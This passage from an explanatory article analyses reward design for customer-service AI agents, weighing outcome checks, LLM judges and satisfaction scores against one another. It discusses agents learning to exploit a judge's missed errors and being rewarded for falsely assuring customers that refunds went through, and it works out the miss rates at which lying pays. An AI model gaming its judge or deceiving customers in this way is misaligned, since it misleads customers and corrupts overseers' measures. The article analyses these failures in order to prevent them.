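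The new agent also had a different model, an expanded set of rules and better tools, so the reward alone does not explain the fall from 25.9 to 9.3 percent. Most of the improvement came from a drop in actions unrelated to what the customer needed, from 17.1 to 1.5 percent. The old scripts may simply have taken many customers through the wrong steps.

An earlier live trial is more informative about the reward because it compared versions of the same model. Reviewers read 800 conversations for each version. They found unsupported claims in 5.0 percent of answers from a version trained to imitate a stronger model, and in 0.6 percent from the version trained with the final reward. Critical errors appeared in 2.8 percent of conversations with the style-trained version and in 0.9 percent with the final version.

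The results only partly apply to voice agents. Customers could reread the agent's messages, and the agent could not issue refunds or change accounts. Its job was mostly to give correct information, which suits a reward that checks claims. A voice agent that handles refunds would also need a check on whether it took the right action.

### What outcome checks miss

Many calls leave nothing useful in a database. When a customer complains about a rude engineer or asks about a confusing bill, the only record may be the agent's own note. A company can check the agent's factual claims against its records, but it needs a person to judge whether the explanation made sense. That person could review a random sample of calls, much as the fundraising firm rang back some of its supposed donors.

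Language models that judge calls also make mistakes, and training can exploit those mistakes. Stoianov and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on 1,025 answers, examined the disagreements, and found 103 real errors that the judge had missed. Results also depended on which model was the judge. GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6 percent of the final agent's answers, and Kimi K3 flagged 1.5 percent. The human reviews are stronger evidence than GPT-5.5's because GPT-5.5 also supplied the judgements used in training, so the agent could have learned to avoid the faults that GPT-5.5 flags.

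The company usually decides which outcome is correct. If AOL had written such a test for its cancellation calls, it could have defined the correct outcome as keeping the subscriber. An agent trained on that test would have kept customers who wanted to leave, and those calls would have passed. A test protects customers only if the correct outcome includes what they asked for and are entitled to.

An agent can also reach the right outcome but handle the call badly. It might issue the £40 refund but interrupt the kettle customer, use terms she doesn't understand and leave her unsure whether the money is coming. The database would be correct, but she might ring again the next day to check. The timing, progress and brevity scores in EVA-Bench would reflect some of these problems, but a curt agent that replied promptly could still pass.

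### Counting satisfaction only after the outcome passes

A company may still want customers to feel well treated. It could count satisfaction only on calls that have passed the outcome check. Suppose a call that fails the check earns 0, and a call that passes earns 0.8 plus 0.2 times the customer's satisfaction. Suppose also that an honest report of a failed refund counts as a pass. With the earlier figures, in which 90 percent of callers sound satisfied after good news and 20 percent after bad news, the average rewards are:

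- 0.98 for a refund that goes through;
- 0.84 for an honest report that it failed;
- 0 for a false assurance, if the check catches it.

A weighted sum of the two scores can also work. If the outcome has weight w and satisfaction has weight 1 − w, an agent earns more for admitting that a refund failed than for falsely assuring the caller that it went through whenever w is above 0.41. Any w above 0.5 is enough even if every caller loves good news and hates bad news. But a false assurance still earns some reward under this design, whereas it earns none when the outcome check comes first.

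The 0.84 reward for an honest failure also leaves the agent little reason to try again or find another way to pay, because getting the refund through adds only 0.14. The company could lower the basic reward for an honest failure from 0.8 to 0.4, bringing the average to 0.44. This would make success more valuable by comparison, but it would also make lying more tempting when the check is unreliable. A false assurance would earn more than an honest failure if the check missed more than 45 percent of false assurances, compared with 86 percent under the higher reward.

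Checking the payment log will catch nearly all of an agent's false claims that it issued a refund, but a language model reading the transcript may miss many more of them, especially vague ones such as "you should be fine now".

Scores for conversation skills need the same condition. In *DUPLEXWORLD*, Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) point out that a system that never acts would score almost perfectly at ignoring distractions and reasonably well on turn-taking. Of the five voice agents they tested, those that conversed best were not the best at completing tasks. Their task score multiplies several pass-or-fail results, such as whether the final records are correct and whether the agent said what it had to, so a single failure makes the whole score 0.

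There is little evidence yet on how the combination works in training. Han and colleagues proposed a similar condition for Meta's heart reactions but didn't test it. T-Tech's reward doesn't include customer satisfaction, but it does penalise some kinds of poor manner. T-Tech's reviewers had noticed the agent ignoring customers' frustration and delivering bad news badly, and the final reward includes checks on how the agent communicates an unfavourable decision.

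Such checks may be a safer way to encourage courtesy than a score for the customer's mood. A false assurance could raise a mood score by making the customer happier, but it wouldn't count as a better way of telling her that the refund failed. If the company also wants her opinion, it can delay the rating, as Liang and colleagues did, until the refund is due and she knows whether the £40 arrived.
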